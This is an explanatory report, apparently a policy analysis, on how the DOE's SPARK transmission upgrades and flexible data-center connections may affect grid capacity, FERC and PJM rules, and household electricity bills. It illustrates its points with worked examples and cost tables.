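Data centers tend to draw power day and night, although their demand can fluctuate with the computing work. The extra capacity from dynamic line ratings varies with the weather.

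The two-line example shows how large the gap can be. This table uses the limits calculated earlier for Drake wire and assumes that the area's other customers use more power in hot weather:

| Weather | Limit if one line fails | Other customers | Left for a 200 MW data center | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild and windy | 705 MW | 200 MW | 505 MW | None |
| Hot, with a light breeze | 408 MW | 300 MW | 108 MW | 92 MW |
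| Hot and still | 335 MW | 300 MW | 35 MW | 165 MW |

The lines could serve two such data centers in the mild hour, but only a sixth of one data center's needs in the hot, still hour. New wire on both lines would remove the shortfall. If it carried 65% more in that hour too, the limit would be about 553 megawatts, leaving 253 megawatts for the data center.

The data center could also avoid waiting for new wire by agreeing to use less power when the lines are full. If it had to cut 165 megawatts for 50 hours a year, it would give up about 8,250 megawatt-hours, or 0.5% of its annual use. It could cover the shortfall with batteries or generators, or it could postpone some computing or move it to another site.

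### The Duke study of flexible data centers

*Rethinking Load Growth*, a February 2025 Duke University study by Tyler Norris and colleagues, examined how much demand the grid might serve on such terms. It covered 22 grid areas that account for about 95% of US peak demand. The researchers added a constant new load to each area's hourly demand records from 2016 to 2024. They assumed that the new customers would cut back whenever needed to keep total demand below the area's previous seasonal peak.

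| Share of annual energy the new customers give up | New demand the grid could serve | Average hours with a cut per year | Average length of a cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 | 1.7 hours |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 | 2.1 hours |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 | 2.5 hours |

A quarter of a percent of a year is about 22 hours, but the cuts in the first row are spread over 85 hours because most are partial, and the average cut is about a quarter of the new demand. In nearly 90% of the hours with a cut, the new customers could keep at least half their load running.

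The estimates are high because the US grid is built to meet demand in a few extreme hours. Norris and colleagues found that average demand was 53% of the peak in the areas they studied. Existing power plants could therefore produce much more energy over the year, though running them more often would burn more fuel and leave less time for maintenance.

The study did not test whether the lines could deliver that power. Norris and colleagues presented their numbers as a first estimate of the room for new demand, with detailed local studies to follow. SPARK could help with delivery. Where plants have spare output for all but 85 hours a year, an upgraded line lets more of that output reach the data center.

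In late 2025, Camus Energy, the modeling firm encoord and researchers at Princeton University studied six possible data center sites in PJM. They found that flexible connections, combined with power sources the developers would provide, could bring data centers online three to five years sooner. Camus sells software for managing flexible connections, so it has an interest in the result. But the study included transmission line limits, which Duke's did not.

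Data centers can also adjust their own power demand. In a 2025 test in Phoenix, the company Emerald AI cut the power use of a cluster of 256 AI chips by 25% for three hours while keeping the most important computing jobs within agreed performance limits. The test was useful, but a large data center has many thousands of chips, and customers who pay for instant answers may accept less delay than researchers training a model.

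Developers have a strong reason to accept some interruptions if doing so lets them open sooner. A data center that opens one year earlier gains a full year of computing. If interruptions took away 0.5% of each year's computing, it would take 200 years to cancel that gain. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC’s large load directives*, argues that customers who are ready to reduce their demand will get power faster. Utilities want automatic controls and penalties in the contract because these customers might not actually cut back on the hottest afternoon.

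### Federal action on large connections

FERC regulates interstate transmission, while states oversee most retail electric service. Data centers involve both federal and state jurisdiction because they are retail customers that often connect directly to the transmission grid.

On October 23, 2025, DOE proposed that FERC set national rules for connecting large customers to the grid. Morgan Lewis' *FERC Presses Grid Operators on Data Center, Large Load Interconnections* (2026) quotes DOE's aim of making these connections "timely, orderly, and non-discriminatory". The proposal covered customers above 20 megawatts and favored faster studies for those that agreed to reduce their demand when needed. In December, FERC told PJM to write clear rules for data centers that share a site with a power plant.

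FERC then chose to work through the six grid operators it regulates, ordering them on June 18, 2026 to defend or change their rules for large customers. It had preliminarily found that the existing rules may be unjust and unreasonable, the legal standard it must meet to require changes, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Moves to Speed Interconnection of Data Centers and Other Large Loads*. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* notes that the orders did not themselves change any rules.

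FERC told the operators to address five subjects:

- faster studies, including the use of alternative transmission technologies
- protection against shifting costs to other customers
- data centers that share a site with generation
- new kinds of transmission service for flexible customers
- studies of power plants meant to serve large customers nearby

It also gave them 30 days to report on how they would ensure enough generation for existing and new large customers. The first subject could matter most for SPARK's technologies, because if operators have to consider sensors or flow-control devices when they study a data center, they may find a cheaper solution than a new line.

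*Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reports that FERC did less than the administration wanted but put the operators on a "short leash". The Department of Energy (2026) still welcomed the orders, and Deputy Secretary Danly said they would support flexible arrangements and speed up new generation. FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would dictate solutions if the operators failed to act, according to *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026).

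On October 9, FERC rejected most of PJM's first attempt at new rules. PJM had proposed interim service for large customers and a "bring your own new capacity" rule, which would have let it cut power to those without matching new generation. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* that FERC thought the power cuts intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory. FERC favors flexible service, but it limits how grid operators can impose it.

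Gayed (2026), in *Six Grid Operators Answered FERC on Data Centers. Now Comes the Bill*, an investor newsletter, reports that all six grid operators filed new proposals between November 13 and 19, and expects the changes to discourage speculative requests. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reports that PJM proposed studying large customers and power plants together in a single one-year review, while other operators focused on flexibility, new generation or clearer costs.

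A combined study could show when a new power plant would relieve a line that a new data center would fill, but it could also tie hundreds of projects to one schedule. Miller (2026), in *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*, argues that PJM's plan would slow down both power plants and customers. Miller works for an association of corporate energy buyers, who want fast connections and are the group the plan is supposed to help.

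FERC normally has 60 days to act on proposals like these, so decisions are likely around mid-January 2027 unless it asks for more information. It has already approved a service in the Southwest Power Pool, the grid operator for much of the central United States, that lets large customers connect on a non-firm basis, meaning the operator can reduce their power when the grid is full. Customers on this kind of service could use the extra capacity from dynamic line ratings because they don't need it every hour.

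### Are wires or power plants the tighter limit?

In its July 2025 reliability report, DOE emphasized power plants more. It modeled the grid in 2030 with about 100 gigawatts of added peak demand, half of it from data centers. It assumed that 104 gigawatts of existing plants would close and that developers would add 209 gigawatts, of which only 22 could run on demand for long periods. Under those assumptions, the time in which some customers would lack power rose from about 8 hours a year to more than 800. DOE's warning that blackouts could become 100 times as frequent comes from this increase.

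The closures account for much of that increase, but the modeled rise was still 34-fold without them. Keeping old plants open would therefore help but would not be enough to serve the demand DOE expected.

Critics said DOE's assumptions were too pessimistic. The Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University objected that, among new plants, DOE counted only those at an advanced stage of development. Few of those were due after 2026, so the model left out most of what developers might build by 2030 as prices rose. DOE also assumed that all announced closures would happen, although owners often delay them when power is scarce. Several state attorneys general asked DOE to reconsider the report, which the department has used to support emergency orders that keep coal plants open.

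These are serious objections to the 100-fold figure, but they don't show that the country has enough power plants. PJM's December 2025 auction for capacity in the year starting June 2027 fell about 6.6 gigawatts short of its reliability target. Rewiring lines within PJM can help one part of the region draw on spare plants in another, or help bring in power from outside, but it can't close a shortage that covers the whole region.

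DOE's model also can't show which limit is tighter for a particular data center. It counted the links between large regions of the country but treated power as if it could move freely within each one. A city whose only line was full would look well supplied as long as its region had enough power plants. The report is therefore useful for judging the need for SPARK's two big regional links, but much less useful for judging a 20-mile reconductoring job.

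The two limits are often connected. Many planned plants are waiting for permission to join the grid, and the studies of their requests can call for new lines or substations. In those cases, a better line can help add a power plant as well as a customer. Howland (2026) reports in *FERC approves MISO plan to speed legacy interconnection study process* that MISO has about 125 gigawatts of generation and storage in the groups of requests covered by its plan to speed up these studies. In *Grid operators making ‘significant progress’ on generator interconnection reform*, Howland (2026) reports that in June the trade group Advanced Energy United saw significant progress in reforming such studies across the country but no evidence yet that requests were moving faster.

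Equipment supply also limits how fast new power plants can be built. In 2025, developers reported waits of five years or more for some large gas turbines. A line upgrade that lets an existing plant deliver more power is useful during that wait, even if the region will eventually need new plants.

Entergy is preparing for both limits. SPARK would help pay for its dynamic line ratings. Martucci (2026) reports in *Entergy sees progress on Arkansas data center deal, strong Q3 sales* that Entergy has also signed pipeline contracts for enough gas to support 10 new power plants in Louisiana. The company evidently doesn't expect to meet its new demand just by getting more out of its existing lines.

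## What the upgrades may do to household electricity bills

The U.S. Department of Energy expects SPARK to lower electricity costs for about 100 million Americans, but its announcement gives no dollar amount, date or method. It also doesn't explain the 100 million figure, which may just be the number of people the recipients serve. In Daly and Levy's story, officials said only that the upgrades "could" lower costs.

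The direct cost of the projects is a few dollars a year per person. The savings could be larger or smaller than that, depending mostly on how often the upgraded lines are full.

### What a household pays for

The EIA expects the average residential electricity price to be 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026, up from 17.2 in 2025 and 16.5 in 2024. At the 2026 price, a household that uses the average 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year would pay about $159 a month. The agency expects the price to rise to 18.7 cents in 2027.

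| Part of the bill | What it pays for | Average US household, per month | Wholesale cost of the same use in PJM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Fuel and running costs of power plants | About $91, including capacity | $64 |
| Capacity | Keeping enough plants available for peak demand | Included above | $17 |
| Transmission | High-voltage lines and substations | About $19 | $17 |
| Distribution | Local wires, meters and repairs | About $49, including other charges | – |
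| Other | Taxes, public programs, grid operators' fees | Included above | $2 |

The rough national split is based on past EIA estimates for all customers. Generation makes up a little over half of the price, transmission a little over a tenth, and distribution most of the rest. Distribution is a slightly larger share for households because big factories and data centers often don't use the local wires. There is no separate national figure for capacity because many utilities own their power plants and charge for them as part of generation.

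The PJM column uses costs per megawatt-hour for January to June 2026 from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). Monitoring Analytics is the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse and design flaws. A cold January made the energy figure unusually high.

A household's electricity bill depends on how much power it uses as well as the price. For summer 2026, EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) forecast a price of about 26 cents per kilowatt-hour in the Pacific states and 15 cents in the Mountain states. But it forecast a slightly lower average bill in the Pacific states, $173 a month compared with $176, because households there use much less power.

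State and local bodies regulate most of the retail bill (Congressional Research Service, 2025), so wholesale market savings reach a household only when its utility or supplier passes them on.

### How and when a SPARK project affects the bill

| Route | Effect on bills | When it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Less congestion | Lower energy costs in most areas | From 2028 for sensors, and 2028–2031 for new wires |
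| Lower capacity prices | Lower, if the shortage of power plants eases | June 2029 at the earliest in PJM |
| New lines deferred | Avoids an increase in transmission charges | Mostly the 2030s, when the new lines would have opened |
| Recipient's share of the cost | Higher transmission charges | Usually within about a year of completion |
| New large customers | Lower or higher | Already in PJM's capacity prices, otherwise when the customers open |

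Households with a fixed supply price may wait another year or more for any change in energy costs. Any change in capacity costs would come late because PJM buys capacity well ahead, and its July 2026 auction already covered the year ending in May 2029.

Bills could rise slightly before they fall, since crews often have to switch a line off to put new wire on it. MISO's market monitor estimated that overlapping outages of lines and power plants in the Midwest caused $540 million of congestion costs in 2024, or 29% of MISO's total in the real-time market (cited in Shreve, Selker and colleagues, 2025, *Transmission Congestion for 2024*). That paper also reports that congestion costs in New York City more than tripled that year, to $52 million, largely because key lines were out of service.

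Deferring a new line can save customers its yearly charges for as long as the delay lasts. The new 9.4-mile line in White's comparison would cost $60.4 million. At a yearly charge of 10–12% of that cost, a five-year delay would save customers $30–36 million. If the region eventually needs the line, customers will pay for it then.

### What the grant saves and what the recipients' share costs

When a regulated utility pays for new wire, the cost goes into its rate base, on which it earns a return. For each $100 that a utility invests, the first year's charge might look like this:

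- **Return to shareholders:** $5.00, if they provide half the money and earn 10%.
- **Interest:** $2.50, if lenders provide the other half at 5%.
- **Income tax on the shareholders' return:** about $1.70.
- **Depreciation:** $2.50, which repays the original cost over 40 years.

The total is $11.70, or nearly 12%. The 10% return is close to actual returns on transmission. FERC set a base return of 9.98% for MISO's transmission owners in 2024, and a settlement gave PPL 10% from June 2023. The charge falls below 10% after about seven years as customers repay the investment. Property taxes add to the charge, but maintenance adds little when the new wire is on an existing line.

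A range of 10–12% is therefore reasonable for the early years. Applied to SPARK, it gives these yearly amounts:

| | Investment | Yearly charge | Per person, for 100 million people | Per household of 2.5 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal grants, kept out of rate base | $1.9 billion | $190–228 million | $1.90–2.28 | $4.75–5.70 |
| Recipients' share | $3.35 billion | $335–402 million | $3.35–4.02 | $8.38–10.05 |
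| Full cost with no grants | $5.25 billion | $525–630 million | $5.25–6.30 | $13.13–15.75 |

If the recipients would have built the same projects without the grants, the grants save customers about $2 per person a year. If the projects depend on the grants, customers pay $3 to $4 more than they would without the projects, and benefit financially only if the upgrades save them more than that.

The table's figures are calculated as if recipients recover their whole share from those 100 million people. But businesses would pay a large part of it, since they use more than 60% of the country's electricity, though they would pass some of that cost on to households through higher prices for goods. TVA and the cooperatives have no shareholders to pay. The developer of the Three Corners Connector may recover its costs by selling capacity on the line.

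Taxpayers fund the $1.9 billion in grants, a one-time cost of about $5.60 per US resident if divided equally. About 70% of Americans are not among DOE's 100 million people, and they help pay for upgrades that may do little for them. But federal taxes take a larger share of income from rich households than from poor ones, while electricity bills take a larger share from poor households. Moving costs from bills to taxes therefore tends to help poorer households in the areas that get upgrades.

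### How much congestion costs

The upgrades would have to save customers $335–402 million a year to cover the recipients' share. That is about 3% of what congestion cost the country in 2024, which Shreve and colleagues estimate at $12 billion. They found that the yearly total never exceeded $6–8 billion before 2021.

Shreve and colleagues started with figures from the regional grid operators' market monitors, who multiply the price difference between two places by the power flowing between them. The seven operators' totals come to about $8.3 billion. Shreve and colleagues then used peak demand to estimate the total for the rest of the country, so nearly a third of the $12 billion is extrapolated. S&P Global (2025) counts $7.9 billion for the organized markets alone. Selker's trade group, the WATT Coalition, benefits from attention to congestion.

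The Department of Energy's draft *National Transmission Needs Study*, published in July 2026, puts congestion costs at $21 billion in 2022, when gas was expensive and a severe winter storm hit, and $11 billion in 2023. The draft takes both figures from an earlier report in the same series, so they are not independent estimates. Utility Dive reports that the department expects the costs to keep rising.

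The newest figures from PJM are much higher. Congestion there cost $3.17 billion in 2025, up 81% from 2024, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*. It cost about $3.54 billion in the first half of 2026 alone, up from $1.26 billion a year earlier, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Power Costs Jump 50% as Data Centers Drive Capacity Surge*.

Full lines also explain much of the recent rise in PJM's energy prices. The average real-time price rose by $20.79 per megawatt-hour between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The monitor attributed $9.43 of that to penalty factors, which are preset prices that apply when PJM can't keep the flow on a line within its limit. Fuel and other consumables added $7.26. For an average household, $9.43 per megawatt-hour comes to about $8 a month, so the case for upgrading the right lines in PJM looks strong.

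### Why the congestion figure is not the possible saving

The earlier two-area example shows why congestion costs are a poor measure of what an upgrade could save. West has a $20 plant and 200 megawatts of demand, East has a $60 plant and 700 megawatts of demand, and one line connects them.

| Line limit | Customers pay for energy | Congestion cost | Customers' net cost if they get all of it back | Net cost if they get 55.7% back |
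|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | $46,000 | $16,000 | $30,000 | $37,100 |
| 500 MW | $46,000 | $20,000 | $26,000 | $34,900 |
| 800 MW | $18,000 | $0 | $18,000 | $18,000 |

Eastern customers pay $60 per megawatt-hour for power that western generators sold for $20, and the grid operator collects the difference. When the limit rises from 400 to 500 megawatts, the congestion cost goes up by $4,000 an hour because more power flows across the same price gap, even though the system costs $4,000 an hour less to run.

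Grid operators are supposed to return the congestion money to customers, mainly through financial rights tied to particular paths. MyChesCo reports that customers recovered only 55.7% of it in PJM's 2025–26 planning year, leaving them $2.2 billion short. At that recovery rate, the first 100 megawatts in the example saves customers about $2,200 an hour instead of $4,000. Fixing PJM's system of financial rights could therefore save customers more than many line upgrades would.

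A better measure of SPARK is the amount of cheaper power its upgrades would let through. If each extra megawatt-hour saved $20, the upgrades would have to deliver an average of 1.9 to 2.3 gigawatts more, around the clock, to cover the recipients' share of the cost. That is 8–10% of the 23 gigawatts DOE claims, so the program could plausibly pay for itself even if most of that capacity is seldom useful.

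DOE's draft study found that most congestion costs arise in 5% of hours, or about 440 hours a year, often in cold weather or when demand is high relative to wind and solar output. Dynamic line ratings are best suited to those hours that are cold and windy.

Price gaps are often largest between regions. According to the same draft, prices across the links between the western grid and the Southwest Power Pool differed by an average of $18 to $33 per megawatt-hour from 2012 to 2023. A gigawatt of new capacity there could therefore be worth roughly $158–289 million a year, although the gap would narrow as more power flowed. Xcel's project to strengthen the connection between Colorado and Texas, which is separate from the Three Corners Connector, would cost customers about $95–114 million a year after its grant. To break even at those price gaps, it would need to carry about 330 to 720 megawatts.

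Shreve and colleagues attribute most of a 6% fall in New York's grid congestion since 2023 to two newly completed transmission projects in the state. Grid Strategies' *Transmission Deployment Saves Consumers Money* estimates that a national building program could save residential customers $6.3–10.4 billion a year after paying for the lines. That estimate is for well-planned, high-capacity lines, so it doesn't apply to SPARK's mix of smaller upgrades. The firm's *Cost of Delayed Transmission* (2025), sponsored by the transmission industry trade group WIRES, estimates what customers lose when such lines are late.

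### Customers who could pay more

Easing congestion can raise prices in areas that export cheap power. Suppose West's $20 plant can produce only 650 megawatts, and the next plant there costs $35. With the line limit at 400 megawatts, the $20 plant can meet all of West's demand and exports. If the limit rises to 500 megawatts, West has to produce 700 megawatts, so the second plant starts up and sets the price at $35.

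Western customers then pay $3,000 an hour more for the same electricity. The whole system costs $3,250 an hour less to run, but the owner of the cheap plant earns $9,750 an hour more, so in this case customers as a whole lose money. If a regulated utility owns the plant, regulators can require it to share that profit with its customers, but customers have no such protection in states where independent companies own the plants.

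In the first half of 2026, excluding the January storm, congestion made day-ahead power around Baltimore and Washington about $14 per megawatt-hour more expensive than at PJM's western trading hub, according to CBRE, a real estate firm that also advises on energy. That gap was about three times as large as in 2025 and comes to roughly $12 a month for an average household. Upgrades that sent more power east would narrow the gap, partly by raising prices in the west.

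On many long links, the end with cheaper power changes with the weather and the time of day. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that flows in the more valuable direction usually account for 61–75% of the value of links between the main US grids. Customers on both sides of SPARK's two big regional links could therefore benefit at different times.

### Capacity prices and data centers in PJM

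In PJM's capacity auctions, power plants compete for payments to be available in a future year. PJM bases the amount of capacity it needs mainly on its forecast of peak demand. When the forecast rises faster than supply, the price rises for all the megawatts PJM buys, including those from plants that have been running for decades.

Capacity costs more than tripled from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026:

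| Cost per megawatt-hour in PJM | January–June 2025 | January–June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | $49.21 | $72.68 | $23.47 |
| Capacity | $6.39 | $19.61 | $13.22 |
| Transmission | $18.82 | $19.88 | $1.06 |
| Other | $1.73 | $2.32 | $0.59 |
| Total | $76.16 | $114.50 | $38.34 |

Energy accounts for most of the increase, but cold weather distorted that figure. Energy cost $155 per megawatt-hour in January, $82 in February, and $40 to $48 from March to June. Capacity costs stayed high throughout. They had already passed transmission costs in June 2025, for the first time since 2019, according to Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

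The monitor estimated the data centers' share by calculating what the auctions would have cost without their demand. It attributed $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction to data centers, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion to them, or 46% of the charges.

Much of this demand doesn't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, the monitor attributed $6.5 billion to data centers, and about $6.2 billion of that was for ones that no one had yet built, Utility Dive reports. The forecasts behind the auctions have grown quickly:

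| Year covered by the auction | Data center demand in the forecast | Part above existing data center demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–26 | 7,927 MW | 4,654 MW |
| 2026–27 | 11,993 MW | 7,892 MW |
| 2027–28 | 17,071 MW | 13,018 MW |
| 2028–29 | 21,470 MW | 16,436 MW |

The monitor estimates that data centers added $11.11 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs in the first half of 2026, or 9.7% of the total, by raising capacity prices. If suppliers pass this on in full, an average household would pay nearly $10 a month for it, more than ten times what the recipients' share of SPARK might cost the same household. The estimate leaves out any effect of data centers on energy and transmission costs.

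A weakness of the method is that it treats data centers as the last customers added and attributes the whole difference in price to them. Removing an equal amount of demand from homes or factories would have lowered the price just as much. But data center demand is what changed, so the method is a reasonable way to explain why capacity became so expensive.

Others blame PJM itself. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) estimate in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in the model PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells access to its own version of the model. New Jersey's utility regulators emphasize obstacles to building power plants. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* that constraints outside the market keep new supply from arriving quickly enough.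 These explanations can all be partly right, because a small error or delay can move the price a lot in a tight market.

SPARK is unlikely to lower PJM's capacity prices soon. The July auction reached its price cap while the shortage of capacity grew (Howland, 2026, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*). The shortage had already grown from about 210 megawatts in one auction to 6,520 in the next, Utility Dive reports. If an upgraded line brought in another 1,000 megawatts from outside PJM, the shortage would shrink and blackouts would become less likely, but the price would probably stay at the cap, so any reduction in customers' bills would come later.

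### Why bills have risen nationally

PJM's experience isn't typical of the whole country. Nationally, average residential prices have risen 33% since 2019, according to Utility Dive's account of a 2026 data update from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. After adjusting for inflation, the average price for all customers rose only 3%. Almost all of that increase came from 2024 to 2025, when prices rose 2.6% more than inflation.

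The underlying database, LBNL's *Retail Electricity Price Trends and Drivers* (2026), covers prices, utility spending and requests for rate increases through 2025. In a 2025 journal article, the laboratory's researchers and their coauthors compared price changes across states from 2019 to 2024 and found that a 10% increase in demand was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. Demand growth may not have caused all of that difference, because large customers tend to choose states where power is cheap. Most of those years also came before data centers began to strain the supply of power plants.

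Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) also says that growth in electricity demand has been associated with lower prices nationally, as customers make fuller use of existing equipment. But it warns that the sudden scale of planned data centers may change that. It says data centers have already raised prices in PJM and contributed to the shortage of grid equipment.

Charles River Associates' *Retail rate trends in the US* (2026) goes further, concluding that, with one exception, data centers did not trigger increases in retail rates. The consulting firm attributes California's increases to wildfires and, for some customers, to the state's rooftop solar program. In the Northeast, it points to wholesale prices, which affect customers there more because the utilities don't own power plants. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United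 States*, a review of the research, also stresses regional causes, including replacing and strengthening old equipment, extreme weather, natural gas prices and growing demand.

Together, these findings show that data centers explain little of the national price increase since 2019 but a significant part of recent increases in PJM. Other costs matter in PJM too. In Pennsylvania, which is part of PJM, the average price households pay for their electricity supply rose 15% in 2026. The Pennsylvania Independent Fiscal Office's *Pennsylvania Electricity Update* (2026) attributes recent price increases mainly to wholesale energy costs and partly to spending on local wires.

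### When a data center lowers other customers' bills

A new data center helps pay for the existing grid, which lowers everyone else's share, but it can require expensive new equipment. Suppose a utility's grid costs $100 million a year and delivers 10 million megawatt-hours, so an average household using 10.5 megawatt-hours pays $105 a year for the grid. A 200-megawatt data center running constantly would add 1.75 million megawatt-hours. The table assumes that every customer pays the same grid charge per megawatt-hour and that upgrades cost 12% of their upfront price each year.

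| Case | Household's yearly grid charge | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No data center | $105 | – |
| Data center, no upgrade needed | $89 | $16 lower |
| Data center, $100 million upgrade | $100 | $5 lower |
| Data center, $200 million upgrade | $111 | $6 higher |
| $200 million upgrade, but the data center never opens | $130 | $25 higher |

A SPARK grant for half of the $200 million upgrade would lower the household's charge from $111 to $100. This example is the strongest argument for using federal money this way, because the utility gains a customer and existing customers still end up better off. The last row shows why regulators worry about data centers that reserve power and then don't come.

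### Who should pay

States have responded mainly with large-load tariffs, which are approved sets of utility prices and terms that apply only to very large customers. In July 2025 Ohio's utility commission approved one for new data centers above 25 megawatts in AEP Ohio's territory. These data centers must pay for at least 85% of the power they reserve, even if they use less, for up to 12 years, including a period to build up demand. A data center that reserves 200 megawatts but uses only 100 still pays for 170. Data centers' requests to AEP Ohio then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13, which suggests that many had been speculative.

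Virginia's regulators approved similar terms for Dominion Energy in November 2025, and they take effect in January 2027. Customers with demand of 25 megawatts or more must sign up for 14 years and pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they reserve and 60% of the generation.

These tariffs protect customers from paying for a utility's unused lines. They do much less to limit capacity prices, which depend on demand across all of PJM. A strict tariff in Ohio can't prevent a data center in Virginia from raising the price Ohio customers pay. Joe Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, told Industrial Info Resources that the cost falls "on all customers in the PJM footprint" (*Data Centers Create About US$6.3 Billion in Electric Costs for PJM Customers*).

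The monitor wants PJM to take data centers out of the main auction and buy capacity for them in a separate one, with the data centers paying for that capacity. In November 2026, the monitor and state ratepayer advocates also urged PJM to postpone the auction planned for December until it removes data centers from the forecast. They argued that customers could otherwise pay billions in unnecessary costs (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*).

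One reasonable argument against a separate auction is that data centers already pay the same capacity price as everyone else, and utilities have traditionally served any customer who pays the approved rate. A household that installs an electric heater also adds to peak demand, but nobody asks it to pay for a new power plant. Supporters of a separate auction usually answer that a single data center can add as much demand as a small city, in much less time than it takes to build a plant.

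In January 2026, DOE and the governors of the PJM states also proposed increasing supply through a special auction that would offer new power plants 15-year contracts, according to Oddsson Cricco (2026), in *PJM States Urge Action as Delays Threaten Reliability*. PJM first aimed to buy 6,800 megawatts. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said that amount could now shrink to as little as 630 megawatts because utilities have lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers, according to Howland (2026), in *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. If the lower forecasts are right, some of the demand that helped push up earlier capacity prices may never appear, but customers will still owe the resulting charges.

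In March 2026 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. They agreed to build, bring or buy the new power generation their data centers need, and to pay for the grid upgrades that serve those centers. They also promised to negotiate separate rates with utilities and states, and to pay for the power and equipment built for them whether or not they use it.

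The pledge addresses most of the complaints about data centers, but it is voluntary and has no penalty for breaking it. It also covers only the companies that signed. Many data centers belong to developers that rent them out, so the pledge may not cover the company that contracts with the utility. States can make the same commitments binding by writing them into tariffs, as Ohio and Virginia have partly done.

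Under these arrangements, a developer can keep its promise to pay for new upgrades without paying for a line its data center needs that a SPARK project has already upgraded. Taxpayers and the utility's other customers will have paid for that work. The data center would still contribute over time through the transmission rates that all customers pay. Regulators could also charge new large customers part of the cost of any recently upgraded line they use, but FERC would have to approve the charge where it sets the transmission rates.
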